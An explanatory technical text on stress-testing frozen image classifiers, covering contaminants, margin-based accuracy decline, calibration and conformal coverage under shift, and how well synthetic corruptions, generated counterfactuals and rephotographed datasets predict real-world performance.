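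Random erasing is a form of augmentation that fills a random rectangle in some training images with a constant or random values. This discourages a network from depending on any one part of an object, which should also help with real dirt. But the network also learns to ignore flat rectangles, so a test with blank squares stays within the training distribution, as a 90-degree rotation test would after training on images rotated by 90 degrees. Good results on this test don't show that the classifier will also ignore an irregular flake with a bright rim.

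Training recipes for vision transformers often include random erasing, and the owner of a frozen model may not know whether its developers used it. The tester can look for a clue by replacing the flat square patch with an irregular flat blob of the same area in the same position. If accuracy drops sharply, the classifier's tolerance may be specific to rectangles. A textured blob is closer to real dirt, but it may also be harder for a classifier that never trained with erasing.

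The closest evidence comes from an experiment that involved retraining. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) adapted a model that outlines tumours and the tissue around them. They pasted real artefacts into its training images and compared this with erasing areas of the same shape and with covering a similar share of the image with clean tissue. Across three training runs, real artefacts gave better results than either alternative on heavily contaminated images. The test artefacts were new to the model but also pasted in, which favours the model trained on pasted ones. Still, erasing evidently didn't teach the model everything it needed to cope with real artefacts.

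The same three versions would make a good test of a frozen classifier. The clean tissue shows how much harm the pasting itself does through seams and slight differences in colour. The blank shape adds the effect of an unnatural gap, and the real artefact adds the effect of its own appearance.

Testers can sometimes use contaminants that others have already collected. Parreño Centeno and colleagues outlined artefacts such as folds, pen marks, air bubbles and dust in 1,661 regions from 1,194 slides. For skin images, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes hand-drawn outlines of ink marks in ISIC 2019, another large public collection. An outline doesn't record how transparent the ink is, and ink cut out along it keeps some of the colour of the original patient's skin.

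The number of different examples of each contaminant limits what a test can show. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues used 20 examples of stray cells but only one grease drop, so their grease result applies only to that drop, however many images they put it on. Supposedly clean images also need checking, because *GrandQC*, which describes a tool for finding artefacts, reports that virtually all digitised slides contain them.

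An image generator could add contaminants without cutting and pasting, but it may change more than the tester intends. Rahman and colleagues built a generator for skin images with seven adjustable features. When they turned up pigmentation, a separate network's reading for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its reading for blue-white veil, another feature, rose by 7.2. They also tested classifiers that had trained on shuffled labels and so couldn't have learned what melanoma looks like. Even these classifiers responded significantly to some of the changes, so a significant response alone doesn't show that a classifier has learned to use a feature.

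### Patches built to deceive

An adversarial attack can also use a visible patch, which is designed to cause errors, whereas dirt causes them only by chance. The attacker starts with random colours and adjusts the patch step by step to raise the score of a chosen wrong class, usually over many images and positions. The finished patch can work without touching the object.

Irmakci and colleagues distinguish their contaminants from attacks partly because their method needs no access to the model. This holds for the randomly chosen tissue, but not for one experiment in which they picked the ten squares of the bladder slide that had received the most attention from the prostate network and added them to every cancer-free case. The network gave a false alarm in 306 of 316 cases, or 97%. Random bladder tissue, added at a tenth of the amount of prostate tissue, caused false alarms in 16%. The ten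 squares cover about 0.033 square millimetres, a thirtieth the size of an average stray fragment.

Unaltered tissue can therefore do as much damage as a successful attack, but a hospital shouldn't expect false alarms in 97% of contaminated slides, because stray tissue isn't selected for its effect on the classifier. The same caution applies to results from the worst position on a map or the worst of 20 flakes. A tester who reports such a result should also give the average and the number of positions or flakes tried.

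## How accuracy and confidence fail as the shift grows

Rotation, noise and dirt change an image in different ways, but they all cause errors by shrinking the correct class's lead until another class scores higher. Whether accuracy then declines gradually, drops suddenly or falls below chance depends on how much the lead varies between images and whether the disturbance changes it at random or always in the same direction.

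### Four shapes from one decision margin

Take a classifier with two equally common classes, rods and spheres. Its decision margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, so an answer is right when m is positive. Suppose that on clean images m follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for both classes. Accuracy is then

Φ(2) = 97.7%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

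A random disturbance changes each image's margin by a different amount, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The variances add, so accuracy becomes

Φ(2 / √(1 + s²))

which is 81% for s = 2 and 60% for s = 8. This is a gradual decline towards 50%. Accuracy never goes lower, because a random change favours the right class as often as the wrong one.

A systematic shift lowers every margin by the same amount d:

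Φ(2 − d)

Accuracy is 50% at a shift of 2 and 2% at a shift of 4, which is far below chance. This could happen if rods were the darker particles in training and a new detector setting inverted the brightness. The classifier would still separate the two classes almost perfectly, but it would swap their labels. The brain-scan network whose AUC fell well below chance in strong noise may be a real example.

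More often, a disturbance pushes every image towards the same class. If dirt adds 4 to the margins of rods and subtracts 4 from those of spheres, the classifier gets nearly all the rods right but only 2% of the spheres. Overall accuracy is 51%, about the same as under very strong random noise, so you can tell the two apart only from the curves for each class.

Accuracy drops suddenly when the images have similar margins. Each image fails at a particular severity, and accuracy falls gradually only because that severity differs between images. If the standard deviation of the margins were 0.2 instead of 1, accuracy would still be 99.4% at a systematic shift of 1.5, but only 0.6% at 2.5. A test set made of many crops from one micrograph may therefore give a steeper curve than a varied one.

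### When most answers become one class

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) recorded the predictions of four classifiers on altered CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits. As the alterations became more severe, the classifiers predicted some classes increasingly often. On the photographs, strong noise pushed predictions towards "frog" and blur towards "cat". On the digits, impulse noise pushed them towards 8 and rotation towards 2. In one example, noise filled the gaps in a 5 until both halves looked closed, which made 8 a reasonable answer.

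The favoured class depends on the images as well as the disturbance. Brightness changes hardly affected the mix of predicted classes on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they concentrated the predictions in a few digits. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a published table to tell which class its own classifier will favour.

Detecting a collapse needs no labels, only a count of the answers at each severity. The entropy of the answers,

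H = −Σ_k q_k log₂ q_k

summarises the count, where q_k is the share of answers that name class k. For three equally common answers it is 1.58 bits, and if 90% of the answers are "rod" and 5% each are "sphere" and "cube", it is 0.57 bits. A fall in entropy is a warning only if the mix of true classes hasn't changed.

An apparent collapse can also result from a flaw in the test. Yin and Ong (2026), in *Machine Learning of Topological Insulator and Anderson Insulator*, trained a network to sort simulated chains of atoms into three classes, using a 40-by-40 table of numbers for each chain as the image. The classes are defined by a whole number that exists only if the chain has a certain symmetry. Predictions stayed accurate up to high levels of disorder that preserved the symmetry, but with a small amount of disorder that broke it, the network predicted mostly one class. The perturbation wasn't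 label-preserving in that case, because chains without the symmetry don't belong to any of the three classes, so no prediction could be correct.

Accuracy can also fall without the classes merging inside the network. *HOLE* examined how a vision transformer groups CIFAR-10 photographs in a late layer. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the number of groups rose from 33 to 128, but most groups still contained mainly one class. Each class had split into smaller groups, which is a different failure from all images drifting towards "frog".

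### How far the training range predicts the failure point

Predicting the loss of accuracy from the distance between the training images and the new images would save a lot of testing. The best evidence that this is possible comes from electron microscopy. In *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025) trained and tested over 12,000 networks on simulated images of nanoparticles. The networks perform segmentation, marking which pixels belong to a particle, rather than classifying whole images.

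A microscope's lens passes some sizes of detail well and suppresses others, depending on focus and on the lens's imperfections. The contrast transfer function T(q) describes how strongly it passes detail at each spatial frequency q. Rangel DaCosta and Scott compared training conditions, T, with new conditions, T′, using the measure

overlap = ∫ |T(q)| |T′(q)| dq / ∫ |T(q)|² dq

They also calculated the share of the available information that the lens transfers by dividing the integral of |T|² by the maximum that the blurring of fine detail allows.

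A simplified lens with three frequency bands shows why both total information and overlap with training are needed as measures. Suppose the lens passed the bands with strengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in training. If the strengths are now 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the total information is unchanged, but the overlap is only 0.36 because much of the detail is in the third band, which was missing from the training images. If the strengths are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the detail is in the same bands as in training, but the image carries a quarter of the information and the overlap is 0.5.

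In nearly 73,000 tests of networks under new conditions, error rose smoothly as the overlap shrank or the information decreased. Some networks did better than on their own training conditions when the overlap was high and the new conditions carried more information. Networks trained near perfect focus, where the lens transfers very little contrast, coped well with other settings, but networks trained elsewhere usually did worst near perfect focus. Measuring the shift only as a focus distance in nanometres would not have revealed this asymmetry.

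The measure predicted the error when the lens changed. But when Rangel DaCosta and Scott changed the sample, testing particles with other crystal structures, neither measure predicted the error consistently, even after they adjusted the formulas for the atomic arrangement. All the images were simulated, so the result also doesn't cover any effects missing from the simulation.

Failures were much more abrupt in powder X-ray diffraction, which identifies the crystal structures, or phases, in a powder from a pattern of peaks. Tong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable machine learning framework for multiphase identification from powder X-ray diffraction*, trained a separate small network for each phase, which gives the probability that the phase is present. They then disturbed real measurements and recorded the probability for phases that really were there:

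| Disturbance | Limit in training | Probability for the correct phase |
|---|---|---|
| All peaks shifted | 0.3° | above 0.999 at 0.3°, sharply lower at 0.5°, near 0 from 0.75° |
| Sample at the wrong height | 0.5 mm | above 0.99 at 0.75 mm; at 1.0 mm, 0.009 for one iron oxide and 0.917 for another |
| Phase diluted in another | 5% by weight | high down to 1% for two phases; lower from 3% for a third |

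The training range predicted the failure point well for shifted peaks, but some networks kept working far beyond it under the other two disturbances. Two iron oxides even gave opposite results at the same height error of 1.0 mm.

Probabilities change little near 0 and 1, but that doesn't fully explain the drops. When the sample moved a quarter of a millimetre, the log-odds for the first iron oxide, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell from at least 4.6 to −4.7. A sweep in steps of 0.75 mm would have shown no warning before the failure.

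The training patterns also included moderate texture, which arises when flat crystals lie in the same direction and changes the relative heights of the peaks. The network still gave a strongly textured sample of molybdenum oxide a probability of only 0.052, a confident "absent" at the usual threshold of 0.5. After one minute of milling, which makes the crystals point in more varied directions, the sample got 0.998. A test set of strongly textured samples like this one would give accuracy far below chance, as with a systematic shift.

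The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tong and colleagues followed single patterns, while Rangel DaCosta and Scott averaged the error over many pixels and images. Averaging many sudden failures that happen at different points produces a smooth curve. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore a fair guide to the average over similar images, but the classifier may still fail suddenly on any one of them.

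### Why confidence can stay high

Because softmax confidence reflects only the winning class's lead, a wrong class with a large lead gets high confidence. The two-class example shows how far confidence and accuracy can separate. On clean images, the classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−4|m|))

where the 4 follows from the mean and spread of the margins. If this formula stays fixed while the images change, the results are:

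| Disturbance of the margin | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Random, s = 2 | 81.4% | 95.9% |
| Random, s = 4 | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| Random, s = 8 | 59.8% | 98.3% |
| Systematic, d = 2 | 50.0% | 87% |
| Systematic, d = 4 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Strong random disturbances raise confidence while lowering accuracy, because they spread the margins in both directions and produce large leads for the wrong class too. After a systematic shift of 4, the leads have exactly the same sizes as on clean images, so no method that uses only confidence could detect this failure.

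Real networks don't always behave this way. When a network's outputs drift towards one cautious answer, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, its confidence falls but can still be much too high. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points under noise, the largest gap of any type of disturbance.

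The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the images into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of images in bin b. Computing it separately at each severity shows where confidence stops being trustworthy.

A classifier's confidence may fall more when images are visibly damaged than when their content is unfamiliar. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers on broad categories, such as "dog", and tested them on kinds of dog that weren't in the training set. On 25 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. When the researchers applied ImageNet-C corruptions to familiar kinds, at severities that lowered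 accuracy by the same amount, confidence fell by 18.6 points, still well short of the 30-point drop in accuracy. Testing with noise and blur may therefore overstate how much a classifier's confidence will fall when clear images show something new.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant chosen on labelled images so that confidence matches accuracy. In the two-class example, the right constant for a random disturbance of size s is 1 + s², which is 5 when s is 2 and 17 when s is 4, so no single value suits a whole sweep. For the systematic shift of 4, no positive constant works. Su and colleagues found that rescaling tuned on familiar kinds of shift narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on new kinds but did not close it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that standard methods, including temperature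 scaling, lost much of their benefit under severe noise.

Rescaling the confidences also can't correct their order, which matters most for a laboratory that refers doubtful images to a person. In most of the collections that Su and colleagues tested, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 15 to 18 points on new kinds. If the laboratory kept referring the same share of images, it would miss many more errors.

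Confidence can still help to estimate accuracy when there are no labels. One method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of clean images above it equals the clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is 96%, then 96% of clean images exceed the threshold. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. On the altered CIFAR-10 photographs, these estimates were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 9.1 when average confidence was used as the estimate. The threshold method would fail completely on the systematic shift of 4.

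### Regions built to be right 90% of the time

Instead of a confidence score, some systems give a region or a list of answers that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the size of the region from measured errors. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, the tester uses the 901st smallest error as the region's radius. A new image's error then falls within that radius at least 90% of the time on average, but only if the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

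Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, tested networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from a single image rather than classify it. The networks trained on computer-generated images, and the test images were photographs of a physical model, either in soft light or under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight.

On new computer-generated images, the regions for orientation contained 89% to 91% of the true orientations. They contained only 9% to 15% under the sun lamp and 21% to 38% in soft light. The regions allowed errors of about 30°, but the average error under the lamp was near 90°. For one version of the network, restoring 90% coverage would have required regions that allowed errors of about 160°, which would include 78% of all possible orientations.

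Adapting the normalisation statistics to unlabelled photographs reduced the average error under the lamp by about 9°, but coverage rose only to between 11% and 20%. The region sizes still came from the computer-generated images. Networks with less training on spacecraft pictures had much higher coverage under the lamp, 53% to 71%, but only because their regions already included about half of all orientations. Testers should therefore report region size along with coverage.

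In classification, the region becomes a list of possible classes, which can grow when the classifier is less certain. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) set up such lists for CLIP and two similar frozen models, using clean photographs of 196 types of car. On strongly blurred photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 64% to 31%. The three models' lists still contained the right type of car 79% to 86% of the time, partly because the lists got longer, with CLIP's growing from an average of about 3 types to 25.

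Coverage was also far below average for some classes and distances, which a 90% target for the average does not prevent. For the worst type of car, the lists contained the right answer only 17% to 34% of the time. Dolgov found a similar pattern for position. Under the sun lamp, one version's regions contained 58% of the true positions for the nearest fifth of spacecraft and 0.1% for the farthest fifth.

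### Lost information or mismatch

A classifier can fail because the image no longer contains the evidence it needs, or because the evidence is there in a form the classifier never learned to use. The first problem calls for a better instrument or a longer exposure, and the second for a different classifier or cleaner inputs. In the two-class example, a systematic shift that lowers every margin by 4 is entirely the second kind of problem, because adding 4 back restores accuracy to 97.7%. The margins alone are not enough to undo a random disturbance, although other parts of the image might still show the correct class.

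The most direct way to check whether a loss in accuracy comes from a mismatch between training and test images is to retrain a copy of the network on disturbed images and leave the original unchanged. Han, Li and colleagues (*The Lift Spectrum*, 2026) did this for a camera with a single light sensor. The camera projects 512 patterns onto a scene, records the total brightness each time, and computes an image from the readings. A network then outlines the handwritten digit in the image. Its score, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, was 57.9 out of 100 with very weak noise. It fell to 36.0 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, where the noise is a tenth as strong as the variation in the readings. A copy retrained at that noise level scored 57.8, so nearly all of the loss came from mismatch. The network on the particle detector also recovered most of its performance after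 retraining.

A retrained copy that fails is harder to interpret, because its score sets only a lower bound on the information that remains. At 10 decibels, the original network scored 0.6 and the best retrained copy 49.9. Another network, which reads the 512 measurements directly without forming an image, scored 56.1 at 10 decibels and 56.3 at 40, so the measurements evidently still held nearly all the information it needed. The copy's lower score therefore doesn't show that the noise had destroyed some of the evidence. Each copy's score also comes from a single training run.

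For the nanoparticle laboratory, suppose accuracy falls from 96% to 78% at 15 degrees of shear, and a copy retrained on sheared images reaches 94% on other sheared images. Then 16 of the 18 lost points come from the mismatch between training and test images, and at most about 2 come from information lost to the shear. The laboratory should also retrain a second copy on the same number of clean images, because extra training alone can raise accuracy.

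Testers often can't retrain a copy of the classifier because they lack the weights or enough labelled images. The easiest substitute is to run another existing classifier on the same disturbed images. If it does clearly better, the images must still contain useful information that the first classifier missed. People who know the subject can also classify the images as a comparison.

People can also do poorly on noisy images that still contain traces of usable information. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), networks trained on images that people could hardly tell apart classified clean images far better than chance. The networks could do this by averaging over thousands of training images, so a single one of those images may still have been impossible to classify.

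A physical limit avoids both problems where the noise model is good. To decide between two known images, a and b, in independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(D / 2σ), with D = √(Σ (a_i − b_i)²)

where the sum runs over all pixels. If a rod and a sphere differ by 2 brightness units in 100 pixels and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, D is 20 and the limit is Φ(1), or 84%. A classifier that gets 80% right has little left to gain, while one that gets 55% right might be replaceable. Real particles vary in size and position, which makes the task harder, so the true limit is usually lower than this formula gives.

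The information measure of Rangel DaCosta and Scott gives a rougher guide for microscopes. It is close to zero near perfect focus in a lens without imperfections, because the particles have almost no contrast there. Poor results under those conditions are weak evidence against a particular network, and changing the focus would probably help more than changing the classifier.

### Networks that are equal only on clean images

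Mismatch also depends on chance events in training. Suppose two features of a nanoparticle, its outline and its texture, always agree in the training images. A network can then rely on either feature, or any mixture of the two, with the same accuracy on clean images. If noise lowers the texture feature by 2 and leaves the outline unchanged, a network that gives texture a weight of 0.8 loses 1.6 from its average margin of 2 and classifies 66% of images correctly. With a texture weight of 0.2, the loss is 0.4 and the accuracy is 95%.

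D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks identically except for the random start, and the networks performed very differently on pixelated photographs. They call this underspecification. Many solutions do equally well on the training data and the clean test, so the random start determines which one the training produces.

Networks can have similar errors on clean images, and even under one kind of shift, but different errors under another. Dolgov trained three spacecraft networks with the same recipe and different random seeds. Their average orientation errors were 17° to 20° on computer-generated images and 56° to 57° in soft light, but 78°, 84° and 91° under the sun lamp. Repeating one of the runs with the same seed on a different computer changed its error under the lamp by 8°.

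Clean accuracy is a better guide when the candidates differ widely. Among 13 models in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, the rankings by clean accuracy and by accuracy on altered images were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A buyer can use clean accuracy to discard the weakest candidates, but it's worth running the sweep on all candidates within about a point of each other.

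## Whether artificial tests predict performance on real images

A severity sweep measures accuracy on images the tester has altered, but the user wants to know how the classifier will do on real images from a weaker beam or a different scanner. Studies that compare the two kinds of accuracy have found anything from close agreement to almost none, partly because they define prediction differently.

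### What counts as a prediction

Suppose the nanoparticle classifier, with its clean accuracy of 96%, faces three changes. The laboratory tests an imitation of each one before the real images arrive:

| Change | Accuracy on imitation | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker beam | 94% | 91% |
| Dirtier film | 92% | 86% |
| New detector | 88% | 76% |

The imitations correctly predict that accuracy falls with each of the three changes, and they rank the drops in the right order. The correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when they are unrelated, is exactly 1 here. But every real drop is two and a half times the predicted one, and the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and real accuracy, is 7 points. A laboratory that needs 90% accuracy would have wrongly approved the dirtier film based on these predictions.

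Some studies also report Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the results. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

A high correlation between scores on artificial tests and scores on real images doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of how much a classifier's performance will drop. The owner of one frozen classifier needs that estimate to check it against a fixed requirement, whereas a buyer comparing five classifiers needs only the right ranking.

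### Early evidence from photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as the corruptions of ImageNet-C. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of the same researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

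More accurate models usually do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They fitted a curve β that gives the usual accuracy on the new photographs for each level of clean accuracy, and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − β(clean accuracy)

For example, if models with 76% clean accuracy usually get 64% on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, a model with the same clean accuracy that gets 65% has an effective robustness of 1 point. The team calculated the same quantity for the artificial corruptions and found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two. Effective robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

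Clean accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, which left very little for any other measure, including accuracy on artificially corrupted images, to explain. The ImageNetV2 photographs also weren't chosen for being noisy or blurred, so there was no obvious reason for noise tolerance to matter. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new test sets better than the average over all corruptions did. But models trained on those corruptions gained little on the new photographs, so the correlation gives no reason to expect that making a model robust to a corruption would also improve its accuracy on new photographs.

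Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion that gains on artificial distortions do not carry over to real images. They collected 1,000 real blurry photographs by searching Flickr for object names plus the word "blurry". Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. They also collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Training a ResNet-50 on two kinds of artificially distorted images lowered its error on the renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed near 8%.

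In the same study, artificial distortions helped little against some shifts. A network that sorted North American shopfronts by type of business had an error of 27.2% under familiar conditions, 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% on images from France. The best of four augmentation methods lowered the French error only to 55.4%. On photographs of clothing, where higher scores are better, random erasing raised the score under heavy occlusion from 41.2 to 42.6. Repainting the training images in the style of artworks raised it to 43.2, although that method doesn't imitate occlusion.

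The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Accuracy on artificially blurred images gives some indication of accuracy on real blur, and accuracy on distorted textures gives some indication of accuracy on paintings, but neither test helps predict accuracy on photographs of French shopfronts. Hendrycks and colleagues also showed mainly that the same training methods help in both settings. A tester can't use their result to predict how much accuracy a particular network will lose on a blurry photograph.

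Even an imitation that goes by the right name can predict badly. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real bad weather for networks that label every region of a street scene. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to clear photographs and used real photographs of similar streets in snow, fog, rain and darkness. Across the networks, the average score on all artificial corruptions correlated with the score on real bad conditions at 0.759. The individual pairs varied widely:

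| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow worked well even though it looks unlike real snow to a person. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. All these correlations use raw scores, so they partly reflect the fact that better networks generally score higher, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. The 0.759 figure therefore probably overstates how much the corruptions themselves predict.

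### Simulating a different scanner

Hospitals would like to know how a classifier will perform on a scanner before they have enough labelled images from it. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tried to predict this with generated images. Their generator encodes an X-ray as a large set of hidden numbers and a few recorded facts, such as the make of scanner. It changes the make, keeps the hidden numbers and rebuilds the image. The resulting image, called a counterfactual, shows roughly how the same patient would have looked on the other machine.

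The team trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one scanner make, Philips or IDC, and tested them on X-rays from the other. It also trained classifiers to sort mammograms from one scanner model into four grades of breast density, and tested them on mammograms from three other models. Each experiment used three architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16), each trained from three random seeds.

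Stammel and colleagues selected real images from the other scanner so that the shares of pneumonia cases and age groups matched those in the original test set. For mammograms, they matched the density grades. Otherwise, errors caused by patients' age could have seemed to come from a scanner used mostly for older patients. Patients may still have differed in ways the team didn't match.

They also applied five simple perturbations to the original images: a change of gamma (which brightens or darkens the mid-tones), more contrast, more brightness, sharpening and blur. They then compared the predicted change in score with the real one for every classifier. The table gives the best simple perturbation in each case:

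| Change | r, generated | r, simple | τ, generated | τ, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Patient's recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

For mammograms, the generated images reached an r of 0.69 and a τ of 0.53, again ahead of the simple perturbations.

The generated images' clearest advantage over simple perturbations was in predicting whether performance would rise or fall. Classifiers trained on IDC images did worse on Philips images, but classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images than on Philips images. The generated images predicted the direction of both changes for all three architectures. The simple perturbations did not predict the improvement and consistently underestimated the drop in performance on Philips images.

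The correlation of 0.93 pools 18 classifiers, nine with a loss and nine with a gain, so a test that only separated these two groups would also get a high r. Such a test would correctly order all 81 pairs of classifiers from different groups, out of 153 pairs in total. If it ranked the classifiers within each group at random, τ would be about 81/153, or 0.53. The reported τ is 0.49. For scanners, then, results on the generated images predicted which change would do harm, but there is no sign that they predicted which classifiers within a group would do worst. The τ of 0.70 for changes of sex is higher than separating the groups alone would give, which suggests some ability to rank classifiers within a group.

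The sizes of the predicted changes were less consistently good. Stammel and colleagues scored the pneumonia classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the images with the highest predicted risk really show pneumonia. For mammograms they used AUC. The mean absolute errors for changes of scanner were:

| New scanner | Generated images | Best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|
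| Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 (sharpening) |
| IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 (blur) |
| Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 (gamma) |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 (contrast, sharpening or blur) |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 (gamma) |

For two of the five scanners, simple perturbations predicted real performance as well as the generated images did, or slightly better. For the Senograph 2000D, the generated images predicted a drop in performance, but the real drop was much larger.

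The comparison also favours the generator in some respects. It was trained on images from the target scanners, though without their diagnoses and without the patients in the test. A hospital that buys a new model of scanner has no such images. Each simple perturbation had one severity, such as a blur of 1.5 pixels, for every classifier and scanner. Testing a range of severities might have found one that matched the real change better, although the tester would need some real images to recognise it. The classifiers were also trained with colour changes and blur, so they were already partly adapted to these perturbations. The perturbations weren't based on measurements of the scanners, so their poor results don't count against a noise model fitted to a particular instrument.

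### Generated weather and artistic styles

A scanner is one make or another, but snow can be light or heavy. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a generator whose changes have adjustable strength. They started from Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps while following a text description. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, such as heavy snow, fog or cartoon style, they trained a small correction to the generator's weights:

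new weights = original weights + s × correction

The number s sets the severity, from 0 to 2.5. The correction stays off for the first quarter of the steps, when the generator lays out the scene, so a dog stays in the same position as s increases and snow gradually covers it. The benchmark contains 192,168 images, and the study tested more than 40 classifiers.

Rankings changed with severity, so the choice of model could depend on which severity was tested. Averaged over the 14 changes, a ResNet-50 classified 91% of the unchanged pictures correctly and a large CLIP model 87%. At a severity of 1, the ResNet-50 still led by 89% to 87%, but at 2.5 its accuracy was 72% and CLIP's was 82%.

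Dünkel and colleagues found that images generated from a plain description of the class differed from ImageNet even before any change, and a ResNet-50 classified only 68% of them correctly. Tuning the descriptions on real ImageNet photographs raised this to 74%. The generator sometimes lost the object, so the team built a filter that discards an image when at least two of four similarity measures fall too low. On images that people had labelled, it removed 88% of the failures and wrongly removed 12% of the good images. A simpler filter based on CLIP wrongly removed 36%, many of them difficult images, which made classifiers look more robust than they were. In a user study, about 1% of the images left in the benchmark didn't show the right class.

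Dünkel and colleagues compared generated weather with real photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV, a dataset with real pictures of ten kinds of object in bad weather. On generated weather, the model's accuracy stayed near 95% up to a severity of 1.5 and fell from 2 onwards, most of all in fog. On the real photographs, accuracy was lower than at any generated severity up to 3. They attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. The generated images therefore isolate the effect of snow better, but a user's photographs of snow will have those other differences too, so the generated test would understate the errors.

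Finally, the team fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on a mixture of generated and original images. Its accuracy on the real renditions collected by Hendrycks and colleagues rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by two points. The generated images therefore share something useful with real paintings and toys, but this doesn't show that a frozen network's accuracy on the generated images predicts its accuracy on the real renditions.

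Some of the measured errors may come from the benchmark itself. Many classifiers failed abruptly at a severity of 1.5 in the cartoon style, and the study suggests that they may have switched to predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class. That label is hardly wrong for a cartoon dog, so the style change doesn't fully preserve labels. The filter also uses CLIP and DINOv2, and versions of both are among the classifiers tested. Images that are hard for these models are more likely to be missing, which may inflate their scores. Severity also has no physical unit, so nobody can convert a failure point of 1.5 into metres of visibility.

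### Varying a real camera

Rephotographing existing pictures with different camera settings produces real camera effects, so they don't have to be simulated. To build ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them. They varied the sensor's sensitivity (ISO), the shutter speed and the aperture, with the room lights on and off, and also used automatic exposure. Each photograph keeps the label of its original picture.

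Software can't fully reproduce these changes afterwards. For example, it can't restore detail lost in an overexposed area. Baek and colleagues found that the usual digital augmentations didn't cover the shifts in their photographs. Adding real photographs to the training images improved results on both ImageNet-ES and the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C. Some exposures were extreme enough to remove the picture's essential features, so a tester should score those separately.

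Unlike most objects, a screen gives off its own light, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of printed pictures. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the new test set has six lighting conditions, up from two in the earlier one. Both sets use 27 combinations of manual camera settings, with shutter speeds from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second and ISO from 250 to 16,000.

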